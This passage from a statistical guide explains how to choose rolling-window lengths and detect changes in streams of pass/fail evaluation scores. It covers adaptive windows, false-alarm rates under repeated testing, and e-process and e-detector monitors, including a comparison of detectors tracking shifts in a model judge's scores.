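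The replay finds the window length that was best on average over the whole history, but a team that has just had a sudden drop wants the length that is best now.

Inoue, Jin and Rossi (2017) choose the window length to minimise the expected squared error of the next forecast. *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities* (Djogbenou, 2026) describes and extends their approach. Apart from the noise in the next observation, which no window can remove, the expected squared error is the squared distance between the window's forecast and the ideal forecast, which uses the true current coefficients. The ideal forecast is unknown because those coefficients are unknown.

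The method therefore estimates the ideal forecast from a much longer stretch of data, the pilot window. It fits a model whose coefficients change linearly over that window, then uses their values at the end of the window to compute the estimate. The forecaster picks the window length whose forecast comes closest to this estimate.

For a plain stream of scores, the team can fit a line to the pilot window and choose the rolling mean closest to the line's value at its right-hand end. With a pilot of 100 scores, that value has a standard error of 0.079, which is larger than the typical error of a good rolling mean. A pilot of 400 scores halves the standard error to 0.040, but it responds more slowly to change. 20 observations after the sudden drop, the end of the longer line reflects only 19% of the drop on average, compared with about two thirds for the shorter one. The team therefore still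 has to choose a length, now for the pilot window. A poor window's mean can also fall close to the pilot estimate by chance.

Djogbenou extends the method to factor-augmented regressions, which forecast one economic series from a few estimated factors, each summarizing common movements in a large set of other series. Because the forecaster estimates the factors from the same window, the window's length also affects the error in those estimates. Djogbenou derives conditions under which the method is asymptotically optimal, meaning that the chosen window's loss approaches that of the best window as the data grow. In simulations, the method substantially reduces the mean squared forecast error.

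The method doesn't necessarily find a "true" window. Quite different lengths can have almost the same loss because of the flat minimum that Nau describes. If the coefficients move all the time, there is no true length, because every window of more than one observation mixes several values. The theory also assumes that the coefficients change smoothly, which is reasonable for a slowly evolving economy but not when a provider replaces a model judge overnight.

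### Averaging over several windows

Pesaran and Pick average the forecasts from several windows instead of choosing a single length. For the running example, the table compares the equal-weighted average of three rolling means, over 20, 70 and 200 scores, with the best and worst of the three alone. The figures are typical errors (root mean squared errors) in units of the pass rate.

| Situation | Best single window | Worst single window | Average of the three |
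|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.028 (W = 200) | 0.089 (W = 20) | 0.046 |
| Drop of 0.10, 20 observations ago | 0.086 (W = 70) | 0.094 (W = 200) | 0.071 |
| Drop of 0.10, 50 observations ago | 0.056 (W = 70) | 0.089 (W = 20) | 0.057 |
| Drop of 0.10, 100 observations ago | 0.048 (W = 70) | 0.089 (W = 20) | 0.049 |
| End of the slide from 0.80 to 0.70 | 0.059 (W = 70) | 0.090 (W = 20) | 0.061 |
| Random walk with q = 0.0001 | 0.068 (W = 70) | 0.093 (W = 20) | 0.065 |

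Twenty observations after the drop, the average is clearly more accurate than any of the three estimates it combines. It is also more accurate than all three on the random walk, and in the other changing situations its error is within 0.002 of the best window's. In quiet stretches, however, the window of 200 has a much smaller error.

The gain comes from giving recent scores more weight. The newest 20 scores are in all three windows, the next 50 are in two and the oldest 130 are in one, so the weight per score falls in steps from 0.023 to 0.006 to 0.002. This approximates exponential weighting, and an exponential average with the same amount of noise does about as well, with a typical error of 0.075 shortly after the drop and 0.063 on the random walk. Neither method requires the team to set a threshold or estimate when a change happened.

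### Windows that set their own length

Averaging gives a compromise that stays the same in quiet and turbulent periods. An adaptive window is supposed to be long when nothing is happening and short after a change. The basic procedure is to start from the newest few scores and lengthen the window while the longer mean agrees with the shorter ones to within the noise. When the two disagree by more than that, the procedure stops, on the assumption that the extra scores come from an older regime. (ADWIN, a well-known change detector, also cuts its window when two parts of it disagree.)

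Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, choose the window length by repeated doubling. Starting at $r = 1$, their algorithm compares the estimate from the latest $r$ observations with the estimate from the latest $2r$. If the two differ by less than a threshold that shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt{r}$, it doubles $r$ and compares again. It returns the current $r$ when the difference exceeds the threshold or the data run out.

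In the running example, we set the threshold at two standard errors of the difference, $2\sigma/\sqrt{2r}$, and ignore the noise in the means. Suppose 256 scores have arrived since the sudden drop. Both means are 0.70 in every comparison up to that of 128 with 256, so the window keeps growing. The mean of the latest 512 scores is 0.75, because half of them predate the drop. It differs from the mean of the latest 256 by 0.05, which exceeds the threshold of 0.035, so the procedure stops at 256, the length of the new regime.

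If only 64 scores have arrived since the drop, the means of the latest 64 and 128 scores again differ by 0.05, but the threshold is now 0.071. At the next doubling, the gap is 0.025 and the threshold is 0.050. The procedure never stops, so the window grows to cover the entire history.

Before Mazzetto and Upfal's work, the usual theory required an upper bound on how far the process could drift in one step. The best window then followed from the same cube-root law as for a steady drift. Mazzetto and Upfal need no such bound. They prove that, with a probability the user sets, the error is at most a constant factor above the best balance of noise and drift achievable by choosing $r$ with the drift known, plus a term that grows like the logarithm of the logarithm of the window length. They also show that no classification algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case.

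The guarantee is particularly good when the pass rate fluctuates without drifting. Suppose the rate alternates between 0.80 and 0.79 with every observation. The rate behind any old score is then within 0.01 of the current rate, so an adaptive window can use all the scores. A team that knows only the step size of 0.01, and prepares for a steady decline at that rate, would use a window of about 15 and accept a typical error of 0.10.

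However, the constant factor matters a great deal in practice. The proof multiplies the noise term by 21, and the algorithm's threshold is four times a cautious bound on the noise. With standard constants for the mean of pass/fail results and a failure probability of 5%, the threshold at $r = 256$ is 1.02, which no difference between two pass rates can exceed because the maximum is 1. A drop of 0.10 would have to be about 130,000 observations old before its gap of 0.05 exceeded the threshold. The theorem establishes how the error scales, but using the method on scores requires a much lower threshold, for which the proof no longer holds.

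### Comparing with every shorter window

Huang and Wang (2023), in *A Stability Principle for Learning under Non-Stationarity*, compare each candidate window with all the shorter ones. When estimating a mean, they check the squared difference between the two windows' means against a threshold that depends on the length of the shorter window. They use the longest window that passes every comparison.

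The extra comparisons make it easier to detect a change. In the earlier example of a drop with 64 new scores, suppose the history has 512 scores and the threshold is two standard errors of the difference being tested. Comparing the latest 64 scores with the latest 128 detects the drop about 28% of the time. Comparing them with all 512 raises this to about 45%, because the longer window gives a steadier estimate of the old level.

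Their guarantee covers the total excess error over the whole stream. They divide the stream into segments within which the level moves by no more than about the standard error of the segment's mean. Ignoring constants, the slide in the running example makes up about two such segments, because its level moves by roughly one standard error in 54 observations. For squared error, the total excess grows in proportion to the number of segments, up to logarithmic factors. In the worst case, no method can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors, and the procedure does not require knowing when or how much the process changes.

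Huang and Wang also tried the method outside finance. One task was to predict daily electricity demand in the Australian state of Victoria from the weather, for 2016 to 2020. The adaptive window performed about as well as a 30-day window, the best of seven fixed lengths. The other task was to decide how many nurses a hospital should schedule each week, using counts of emergency visits for vomiting in New York from 2019 to 2023. Here the adaptive window led to costs 3% to 64% lower than the seven fixed lengths did. The electricity result may be more typical, but matching the best fixed window is still useful because a team can hardly know its length in advance.

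The thresholds needed a multiplier suited to each problem: 0.3 in a simulated regression, 10 for electricity and 5 for the nurses. Huang and Wang acknowledge that setting the thresholds requires knowing the problem's noise level and smoothness, and they list thresholds that adapt to these as future work.

### Thresholds from resampled data

Li and colleagues address that problem with the bootstrap, which measures chance variation by resampling the data. To set the threshold for the newest $i$ scores, their procedure draws $i$ scores from them with replacement and computes the squared difference between the mean of the draw and the mean of the original $i$ scores. It repeats this 500 times and sets the threshold at a chosen percentile of the squared differences, such as the 90th. The procedure rejects a longer window if the squared difference between its mean and the short window's mean exceeds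 this threshold. For pass/fail scores the threshold is close to $2.7\sigma^2/i$, so the two means may differ by up to about 1.64 standard errors of the short window's mean.

They illustrate the rule with 500 observations, a break in the middle and only two candidate lengths, 250 and 500. The longer window's mean lies halfway between the old and new averages, which differ by $D$, so its squared difference from the shorter window's mean is about $D^2/4$. The procedure chooses 250 if this exceeds the threshold.

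In the running example, the threshold for 250 scores is 0.0017. A drop of 0.10 gives 0.0025 and leads to the shorter window, while a drop of 0.05 gives 0.0006 and leaves the longer one in place. With noise included, the procedure picks 250 about 68% of the time after the larger drop and 18% after the smaller one. If nothing has changed, it still picks 250 about 2% of the time. (The nominal rate is 10%, but that applies only when the longer window is many times the length of the shorter one.)

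The shorter window is more accurate once the drop exceeds 0.036, but the expected difference passes the threshold only when the drop exceeds 0.083. For drops between those values, the procedure usually keeps the longer, less accurate window. This is because all methods in this family keep a long window until there is fairly strong evidence against it.

The adaptive methods did much better than fixed windows in the simulations, but the comparison overstates their advantage. In the simplest simulation, the mean of 2,000 observations jumps from 1 to 2 halfway through, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. Over 1,500 forecasts, the squared errors of the estimated mean added up to 17.9 for the bootstrap version and 14.8 for Huang and Wang's original, compared with 85.6 for a fixed window of 250 observations and 502 for all past data. The fixed windows tested were 250, 500 and 750 observations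 long, all far too long for such a big jump. By the error formula for a sudden step, the best fixed length would have been about 34, with a total of about 23, which is still worse than either adaptive method but by a much smaller margin.

The bootstrap is most useful when the noise level changes. In another simulation, both the mean and the variance jumped, and the totals were 64 for the bootstrap version and 298 for the original. The original's threshold equalled almost three standard errors at the initial variance but only about 1.4 after the variance quadrupled, so noise alone repeatedly shortened the window. A pass/fail stream has a milder form of this problem because its variance changes with the pass rate.

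The paper is mainly about financial risk, in particular value at risk, the level that losses exceed on only a small share of days. When the mean followed a sine wave, the bootstrap version's excess loss was about half that of the best fixed window. In two simulations with a randomly drifting mean, however, a fixed window of 250 did better, with totals of 4.9 and 2.7, compared with 5.4 and 3.2 for the bootstrap version.

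On daily losses of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, the bootstrap version's forecasts from the end of 2006 to October 2025 had the lowest average loss, 4% below that of the best fixed window. Huang and Wang's version did slightly better during the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 crash, and a fixed window of 750 days did slightly better during the tariff episode of 2025. A 4% improvement on one index is encouraging, but it doesn't show that adaptive windows perform better in general.

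### Tuning, missed breaks and collapsing windows

The bootstrap version replaces several unknown constants with one setting, the percentile $\beta$, but the right value depends on the task. Li and colleagues used several values of $\beta$ to repeat the simulation with the jump from 1 to 2. Lower totals are better.

| β | Median window, estimating the mean | Total squared error, mean | Total excess loss, value at risk |
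|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 127 | 24.9 | 4.7 |
| 0.90 | 334 | 17.9 | 5.0 |
| 0.99 | 590 | 11.9 | 7.3 |

The strictest standard of evidence works best for the mean but worst for value at risk, so the paper recommends 0.90 as a balance. On this evidence, a team that only wants a mean pass rate and expects rare, large breaks would do better with a higher value.

The same table shows that noise can shorten the window. The median window length at $\beta = 0.90$ was roughly half the 625 or so observations it would have been if the window had always covered the whole current regime. Each comparison has a limited chance of rejecting a good window, but a candidate window of 500 observations has to pass nearly 30 comparisons. Li and colleagues give no error rate for the full procedure. They mention dividing the permitted error among the comparisons, which is safe but generally too cautious.

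The window can be slow to recover from a false cut. To save memory, the efficient version of Huang and Wang's algorithm discards everything older than the current window, so the next window can be at most one observation longer. If chance cuts the window from 200 scores to 20, it needs at least 180 more observations to grow back. Li and colleagues let the window become much longer again at the next step, but this requires storing the old data and running more comparisons.

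Setting the threshold too low can give a higher loss than not adapting at all, while setting it too high can prevent any adaptation. Li and colleagues varied the multiplier in Huang and Wang's thresholds on the S&P 500. At 0.05, the average loss was 2.31%, lower than for every fixed window in the test. At 0.01, the windows became so short that the loss rose to 3.13%, compared with 2.44% when using all past data. At 0.50, the loss was also 2.44%, because the threshold was too high to reject anything.

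### From economic series to scores

Most of the research on window length, including the S&P 500 results, comes from economics and finance. Hassler and Pohle (2019) found in *Forecasting under Long Memory and Nonstationarity* that a medium-sized rolling window seemed to forecast inflation and stock-market volatility best. They explain this as a balance between estimation error and gradual structural change, and that reasoning applies to any stream. The specific lengths and measured gains carry over only if the scores resemble those series in several respects.

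The size of the change relative to the noise is probably the most important factor in choosing the window length. The simulated jump from 1 to 2 was two standard deviations of the noise, while the drop of 0.10 in the running example is a quarter of a standard deviation. The number of observations needed is inversely proportional to the square of this relative size, so the drop, which is one eighth as large, needs 64 times as many. With the bootstrap threshold at $\beta = 0.90$, a single comparison between the newest scores and a long history has an 80% chance of revealing the simulated jump after about 2 observations and the drop after about 100. By then, a plain rolling mean over 70 scores no longer includes any from before the drop.

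An adaptive window therefore hardly speeds up the response to small changes. It can give a steadier estimate in quiet periods, when it grows well beyond a length of 70. If noise keeps shortening the window, that advantage is lost too, and averaging the estimates from a few fixed windows is safer.

Pass/fail scores also cause a problem that continuous data such as stock returns don't have. If the latest 10 results are all passes, which happens 11% of the time at a pass rate of 0.80, every resample is also all passes, so the bootstrap shows no variation and sets the threshold to zero. The procedure then rejects any longer window that contains a failure. Li and colleagues recommend a minimum window length because very short windows are unstable, and for pass rates this minimum has to be quite high. A minimum of 20 cuts the chance of an all-pass window to about 1% at a pass rate of 0.80, but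 at 0.95 the chance is still 36%.

Mazzetto and Upfal also assume that scores are independent, as does the simple bootstrap. A correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring scores triples the variance of a mean, so a comparison that should reject a good long window 10% of the time does so about 34% of the time. For dependent data, Li and colleagues resample blocks of consecutive observations instead of single ones, which preserves short-range correlation. Their block length grows with the cube root of the window length, so a window of 250 scores gives blocks of 7. Blocks of that length would capture the correlation when a user asks five similar questions in a row, but not when a problem affects the same customer's requests all day.

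Regular cycles need separate treatment because they can shorten an adaptive window just as a change of regime would. In the earlier example of a system that does worse at weekends, the dip from 82% to 75% is too small to distinguish from noise with ten scored cases a day. With 1,000 a day, the dip is nearly eight standard errors by Sunday evening, and the procedure will cut the window to the weekend's scores. This will happen every week unless the team first removes the weekly pattern from the scores.

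## Testing a rolling window repeatedly without constant false alarms

An alarm on a rolling mean is a statistical test that is repeated with every new score. Noise can push the mean below the threshold on any of these tests, so the false-alarm rate depends on how often the team checks as well as where it sets the threshold.

### One look at one window

Suppose the pass rate has been 0.80 and the team checks once whether the latest $W$ scores come from a lower rate. If nothing has changed, the window mean has a standard error of $\sigma_0/\sqrt{W}$, where $\sigma_0 = 0.40$. The threshold for a 5% false-alarm probability is 1.645 standard errors below 0.80.

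If the rate has dropped by $D$ across the whole window, the mean varies around $0.80 - D$, with a standard error of $\sigma_1/\sqrt{W}$. It falls below the threshold at least 80% of the time if $0.80 - D$ is another 0.84 of these standard errors below the threshold. The drop has to cover both distances:

$$D \ge \frac{z_{\text{fa}}\,\sigma_0 + z_{\text{det}}\,\sigma_1}{\sqrt{mW}}$$

Here $z_{\text{fa}}$ is 1.645, $z_{\text{det}}$ is 0.84 and $m$ is the number of parallel streams whose scores the team pools. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) derives this formula for monitors that average the correctness of a model's answers over the last $W$ turns of $m$ conversations. The table gives the smallest detectable drop for a window of 20 and a base rate of 0.80.

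| Streams pooled | Scores in the window | One look | 67 looks, error budget split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| 6 | 120 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 18 | 360 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

For the last column, Şenol divides the 5% by 67, the number of turns from 34 to 100, and tests each turn at the resulting level. With a single conversation, the test can then detect a drop only if the success rate falls from 0.80 to about 0.42. Pooling shrinks the detectable drop in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$, but it helps only if the change affects all the pooled streams at about the same time.

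The formula applies to a threshold on the window mean, and other detectors can perform better or worse. In simulations of the detectors Şenol used, the smallest drop with an 80% chance of being detected within 33 turns was about 0.5 for a single stream, 0.2 for six pooled streams and 0.1 for 18.

In the running example, detecting the 0.10 drop in one look takes about 109 scores collected after it. A window of 70 scores has a threshold of 0.721 and detects the drop about 65% of the time.

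With pass/fail scores, the formula is only approximate for short windows. For a window of 20, it puts the threshold at 0.653, which means 13 or fewer passes. At a pass rate of 0.80, that happens 8.7% of the time. Requiring 12 or fewer lowers the false-alarm rate to 3.2%, so no cutoff gives exactly 5%.

### Why a 5% test alarms far more often

If the team keeps the threshold at 0.721 and checks the window of 70 after every score, the 5% applies only to the first full window. Noonan and Zhigljavsky (2019), in *Approximations for the boundary crossing probabilities of moving sums of random variables*, give formulas for what happens next. Let $h$ be the distance to the threshold in standard errors. The probability that the monitor stays silent at the first full window and throughout the next $W$ observations is approximately

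$$\Phi(h)\,\Phi(h') - \varphi(h')\left[h\,\Phi(h) + \varphi(h)\right], \qquad h' = h + \frac{0.82}{\sqrt{W}}$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. The adjustment from $h$ to $h'$ allows for the fact that the monitor checks once per score rather than continuously. With $h = 1.645$ and $W = 70$, the result is 0.77, so the false-alarm rate has already risen from 5% to 23%.

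After that, the chance that a healthy stream has raised no alarm shrinks by about 18% with every further 70 observations. By the 1,000th observation, about 93% of healthy streams have triggered an alarm. Noonan and Zhigljavsky note that for any fixed threshold, the probability of a false alarm tends to 1 as the stream continues.

Repeated checking also increases false positives in ordinary experiments, where each test uses all the data so far. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) explains that in online A/B tests, stopping at the first significant result can make a false positive certain if the experiment may run forever. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated 1,000 surveys in which the tested attributes had no effect and checked each survey after every 10 respondents, from 100 up to 2,500. Conventional tests produced far more than 5% false positives, while tests designed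 for repeated checking stayed below 5%.

False alarms accumulate faster with a rolling window than with a cumulative estimate because the window drops old scores. In an experiment with 2,000 respondents, the next 70 barely change the overall result. A rolling window of 70 contains entirely new scores after 70 observations, so its estimate has another independent chance to cross the threshold through noise alone.

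Neighbouring windows overlap almost completely, and two windows that end $k$ observations apart have a correlation of $1 - k/W$. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest one, ignores this overlap and divides the permitted error by the number of looks, as Şenol does with the 67 turns. This makes it stricter than necessary, especially when the looks overlap heavily.

A run of 1,000 observations contains 931 full windows of 70, so the correction divides the intended 5% false-alarm rate by 931 and tests each window at 0.005%. This sets the threshold 3.87 standard errors below 0.80, at a pass rate of 0.615. The actual false-alarm rate over the whole run is then about 0.8%. Raising the threshold to 0.641, which is 3.33 standard errors below 0.80, gives the intended 5%. These figures assume normally distributed noise. With pass/fail scores, a threshold of 0.641 triggers an alarm at 44 or fewer passes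 out of 70, and the false-alarm rate is closer to 6%.

The correct threshold, 0.641, still makes detection harder. After the drop to 0.70, only about 14% of windows made up entirely of new scores fall below it, compared with 65% for the single-look threshold. Even with repeated tests, the monitor has raised an alarm in only about half of all cases by 140 observations after the drop.

### Setting the threshold by average run length

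A team that monitors indefinitely has no fixed period over which to limit false alarms. It can instead choose an average run length, which is the expected number of observations before a false alarm when nothing changes. *Online change-point detection for a transient change* (2021) sets the threshold for a moving sum this way, using the window length and the known mean before the change.

Noonan and Zhigljavsky (2018) explain in *Approximations for the boundary crossing probabilities of moving sums* that the wait for a false alarm is roughly exponential if the threshold is high. False alarms are then about equally likely in every stretch of the same length. For a window of 70 and an average run length of 10,000, the threshold is a pass rate of 0.650, about 3.13 standard errors below 0.80.

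This target is hard to meet exactly because the threshold must be a whole number of passes. Alarming at 45 or fewer passes out of 70 gives an average run length of roughly 6,700 observations, and alarming at 44 or fewer about doubles it, to roughly 14,000.

A detector with an average run length of 10,000 will often raise a false alarm on a healthy stream before 10,000 observations. With exponential waiting times, this happens in 63% of healthy streams, and nearly 10% have a false alarm within the first 1,000 observations.

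An average run length can also conceal frequent early false alarms. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (Ramdas, 2026) describes a monitor that alarms at the first observation with probability one half and otherwise at the seventh. Its average run length is 4, but half of all healthy streams alarm immediately. In a more realistic example, a monitor has an average run length of 100 and a 10% chance of a false alarm at the first observation. If the mean has shifted by one standard deviation from the start, this monitor detects the shift at the first observation 39% of the time, compared with 9% for a constant-threshold monitor with the same average run length. To keep its average run length at 100, it uses a stricter threshold afterwards, which raises the worst-case average delay from 10.8 to 11.5 observations.

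### Calibrating on streams without a change

The threshold formulas assume independent scores and a constant noise level. A team can avoid these assumptions by running its monitor on past streams in which nothing changed and choosing the most sensitive threshold at which no more than 5% of them trigger an alarm. If the past streams contain the usual correlations and weekly cycles, the threshold will allow for them.

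The difficulty is that 5% is a small proportion to verify. If the true false-alarm rate is $f$, the probability that $n$ independent streams all stay silent is $(1-f)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound for the rate, with 95% confidence:

$$f = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

Şenol calculates that when 12 streams produce no alarm, the false-alarm rate can still be as high as 22%. With only two such streams, it can be 78%. Lowering the upper bound to 5% takes 59 streams without an alarm, each as long as the period the team wants to cover. For a horizon of 1,000 observations, the team needs 59,000 scores from streams with no shift, collected separately from those used to choose the threshold.

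Testing a calibrated threshold on new streams can show that it is too loose. In one experiment, Li calibrated the thresholds of two classical detectors, Page-Hinkley and Shiryaev-Roberts, to a false-alarm rate of about 10%. Of 60 new streams without a change, Page-Hinkley raised an alarm on 11.7%, which is well within chance, and Shiryaev-Roberts on 26.7%, which is far too many to be chance.

A team also has to know that nothing changed in the past streams. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) point out in *E-detectors* that even a valid threshold, let alone an efficient one, can be hard to compute without a good sample from before the change or a known, stable distribution. If the history contains an unnoticed change, calibration includes its effect in normal variation, which makes the monitor less sensitive to similar changes.

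### Betting against "no change"

An e-process is a running measure of evidence against "no change" that can be checked at every step without raising the false-alarm rate. It needs no calibration streams or fixed horizon. It is easiest to understand as the wealth of someone who bets that the pass rate has fallen.

The bettor starts with a wealth of 1. Before each score $x_t$ arrives, the bettor chooses a stake $\lambda_t$, which may depend on earlier scores but not on the one about to arrive. The score then multiplies the bettor's wealth by

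$$e_t = 1 + \lambda_t\,(0.80 - x_t)$$

A pass ($x_t = 1$) multiplies the wealth by $1 - 0.2\lambda_t$, and a failure ($x_t = 0$) multiplies it by $1 + 0.8\lambda_t$. The stake $\lambda_t$ has to be between 0 and 5, since a larger one would make the wealth negative after a pass.

If the pass rate is still 0.80, the expected multiplier is $0.8(1 - 0.2\lambda_t) + 0.2(1 + 0.8\lambda_t) = 1$, so no choice of stakes can produce an expected profit. If the rate has fallen to 0.70, the expected multiplier is $1 + 0.1\lambda_t$, which favours the bettor.

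Ville's inequality limits how often luck alone can make the bettor rich. If nothing has changed, then for any level $c$ above 1,

$$P(\text{wealth ever reaches } c) \le \frac{1}{c}$$

To see why, suppose the bettor stops on reaching 20 or after $n$ scores, whichever comes first. All the bets are fair, so the expected final wealth is 1. Wealth is never negative, so this expectation is at least 20 times the probability of reaching 20. That probability is therefore at most 1/20, however large $n$ is. A team that raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20 has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one, even if it checks after every score for years.

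The table shows the bettor's wealth over ten results, seven of them passes. A stake of 0.625 multiplies the wealth by 0.875 after a pass and 1.5 after a failure. These multipliers are 0.70/0.80 and 0.30/0.20, the probability of each result at a pass rate of 0.70 divided by its probability at 0.80. If the pass rate has dropped to exactly 0.70, this stake makes the wealth grow fastest in the long run.

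| Position | Score | Wealth, stake 0.625 | Wealth, stake 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.15 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.19 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.09 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 0 | 1.01 | 0.14 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0 | 1.33 | 0.21 |

With the smaller stake, ten results at a pass rate of exactly 0.70 raise the wealth to 1.33. If the results continue in the same proportion, it reaches 20 after about 106 observations. The larger stake loses money on the same results, even though the bettor is right about the fall, because each pass halves the wealth. A poor stake slows or prevents detection but doesn't affect the false-alarm guarantee.

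Since the size of a real drop is unknown, the bettor can learn the stake from past scores. Li sets the stake to the average past gap between baseline and score, divided by the average squared gap, and caps it so that wealth can't become negative. At a steady pass rate of 0.70, the average gap settles near 0.1 and the average squared gap near 0.22, which gives a stake of about 0.45. Wealth then grows only about 7% more slowly than with the ideal stake.

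The guarantee requires every bet to be fair given everything that has happened so far. The scores don't have to be normally distributed or have constant variance, but the expected value of the next score must always be 0.80 if nothing has changed. Correlated scores violate this condition, because a bettor who raises the stake after a failure can profit from the correlation alone. Li's monitor for a changed judge avoids the problem by scoring items drawn at random from a fixed set.

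An inaccurate baseline causes a similar problem. If the baseline is 0.80 but the true pass rate has always been 0.79, the wealth of a bettor who learns the stake will eventually grow large. Li's monitor for the product itself allows for this by testing whether the mean has fallen more than 0.05 below the baseline. In the running example, such a margin would delay detection considerably. At a pass rate of 0.70, the bettor would need about 470 observations to reach a wealth of 20 when betting against 0.75, compared with 106 when betting against 0.80.

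### A new bet at every observation

An e-process can be slow to detect a change that comes after a long quiet period, because it counts evidence from the start. With a constant stake of 0.625, a typical bettor loses about 2.5% of their wealth per observation while the pass rate stays at 0.80. After 1,000 quiet observations, around $10^{-11}$ of the starting wealth is left. If the rate then drops to 0.70, the bettor first has to recover those losses, and the alarm comes about 1,020 observations after the drop.

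Learning the stake reduces the losses, since a bettor who sees no gap bets very little. But the stake rises slowly after the drop because the 1,000 old scores still dominate the average gap. Even if the bettor had lost nothing before the drop, the wealth would take about 380 observations to reach 20.

Shin and colleagues solve this problem by opening a new bet at each observation. A bet opened just after the change has no losses to recover. The monitor adds up the wealth of all the bets, which they call an e-detector. If all the open bets use the same stake, a single running total $M_t$ is enough:

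$$M_t = e_t\,(M_{t-1} + 1), \qquad M_0 = 0$$

Each step adds one unit for the new bet, then multiplies the whole total by the result of the latest score. With a stake of 0.625, the total rises to 15.1 over the ten results in the table, after the bettor has paid in 10 units.

The amount paid in also determines the false-alarm guarantee. The bettor pays in one unit per observation, and fair bets keep the expected total equal to the expected amount paid in. If the monitor alarms when the total reaches 1,000, the bettor must have paid in at least 1,000 units on average by then, so the average run length is at least 1,000 observations.

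Ignoring noise, a bet opened at the moment of the drop to 0.70 takes about 245 observations to grow from 1 to 1,000. The running total usually reaches 1,000 sooner because it includes other bets opened shortly before and after the drop. A longer quiet spell before the drop doesn't increase this delay. Shin and colleagues also consider tracking only the most successful bet, but they recommend the sum because it raises an alarm sooner at the same threshold.

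An e-detector does not limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm. According to Ramdas, it still satisfies a stronger condition than a minimum average run length: with a threshold of $c$, the probability of a false alarm within the first $t$ observations is at most $t/c$. This rules out monitors such as one that alarms immediately half the time. To keep the probability of a false alarm within 1,000 observations to at most 5%, the threshold has to be 20,000. A bet opened at the drop reaches that threshold after about 350 observations.

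The rolling mean with a threshold of 0.641 has a similar false-alarm rate over 1,000 observations and detects half of such drops within about 140 observations. It is faster than the e-detector because its threshold is set for independent pass/fail scores with a known pass rate, whereas the e-detector's guarantee also covers scores with other distributions and changing variance. If the team trusts its model of the scores, the rolling mean may be the better choice.

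Shin and colleagues also explain how to open new bets and still limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm. The bets start with different amounts of money that add up to at most 1. For example, the bet opened at observation $j$ could start with $1/(j(j+1))$. However, later bets start with very little money. A bet opened after 1,000 observations would need about 600 more to reach 20 on its own, and one opened after 10,000 would need about 760. The delay typically grows with the logarithm of the time before the change, so it has no upper limit.

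As a demonstration, Shin and colleagues monitored the points difference in each game of the Cleveland Cavaliers, a US basketball team, from 2010 to 2018. They looked for a rise in the average from −1 or lower to above +1. They assumed only that no team would win by more than 80 points, and they set a minimum average run length of 1,000 games, more than ten regular seasons. The alarm came during the 2014–15 season, the first after the star player LeBron James returned to the team.

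These bets still need a specified range of normal behaviour. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) develops e-detectors for cases where the distributions before and after the change are both unknown, which is closer to what a team without a reliable baseline faces.

### Three detectors on the same judge scores

Li compared a rolling z-test, a calibrated Page-Hinkley detector and an e-process on a model judge's scores. A z-test measures the difference from the baseline in standard errors, as in the calculations above. Page-Hinkley adds up deviations from a baseline and raises an alarm when the total moves far enough.

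Each simulated stream had 1,200 positions, and at every fifth position the judge re-scored an anchor item, a fixed item with a frozen human label. All three detectors monitored the gap between the judge's score and the human label. The judge either stayed the same throughout or, at position 300, was replaced by a more lenient model, was given a stricter prompt, or had its scores artificially lowered by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Li ran 60 streams for each condition on each of two datasets, HelpSteer2 (assistant responses) and TL;DR (summaries).

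Delays in the table are medians, in stream positions.

| Dataset and detector | False alarms | Lenient model: detected, delay | Strict prompt: detected, delay | Artificial shift: detected, delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, rolling z-test | 75% | 73%, 130 | 73%, 138 | 73%, 40 |
| HelpSteer2, Page-Hinkley | 8% | 8%, 555 | 65%, 530 | 100%, 295 |
| HelpSteer2, e-process | 3% | 97%, 498 | 97%, 370 | 97%, 120 |
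| TL;DR, rolling z-test | 67% | 83%, 168 | 83%, 72 | 83%, 50 |
| TL;DR, Page-Hinkley | 3% | 40%, 550 | 100%, 248 | 100%, 165 |
| TL;DR, e-process | 3% | 83%, 555 | 100%, 205 | 100%, 140 |

The rolling z-test has the shortest delays, but its detection rates are a poor measure of its sensitivity. It alarmed in every stream, so the detection rate is only the share of streams in which the first alarm came after the change at position 300. On HelpSteer2, the first alarm came before the change in 16 of the 60 streams and after it in the other 44, which gives the 73% detection rate. On TL;DR, 10 first alarms came before the change and 50 after.

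The high false-alarm rate is expected with repeated testing. If 16 of 60 healthy streams alarm within the first 300 positions, and the risk stays constant, about 71% will alarm within 1,200 positions, which is close to the 75% Li found.

Page-Hinkley raised few false alarms but missed the subtler changes. On HelpSteer2, it detected the lenient model in 8% of streams, the same as its false-alarm rate. The e-process detected that change in 97% of streams, with a median delay of 498 positions, or about 100 anchor scores. With only 60 streams per condition, chance could easily explain the difference between 3% and 8% false alarms, but not the difference in detection rates.

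The three detectors had different nominal error levels. Li ran the z-test at 5% per look, calibrated Page-Hinkley to 10% over the whole stream using 60 separate streams without a change, and limited the e-process to 10% over any horizon. Li doesn't state the z-test's window length. The comparison therefore shows the effect of leaving a repeated test uncorrected, but not how a rolling mean with a properly calibrated threshold would have performed.

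The study is a preprint by a single author, who also designed the e-process monitor. It resamples its streams from about 1,500 scored items per dataset, so the 60 runs reflect the chance order of the items rather than 60 separate deployments. The change always came after about 60 anchor scores, which is too early to show how much a long period without change would slow down the e-process.

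## Detecting a sudden change at an unknown time

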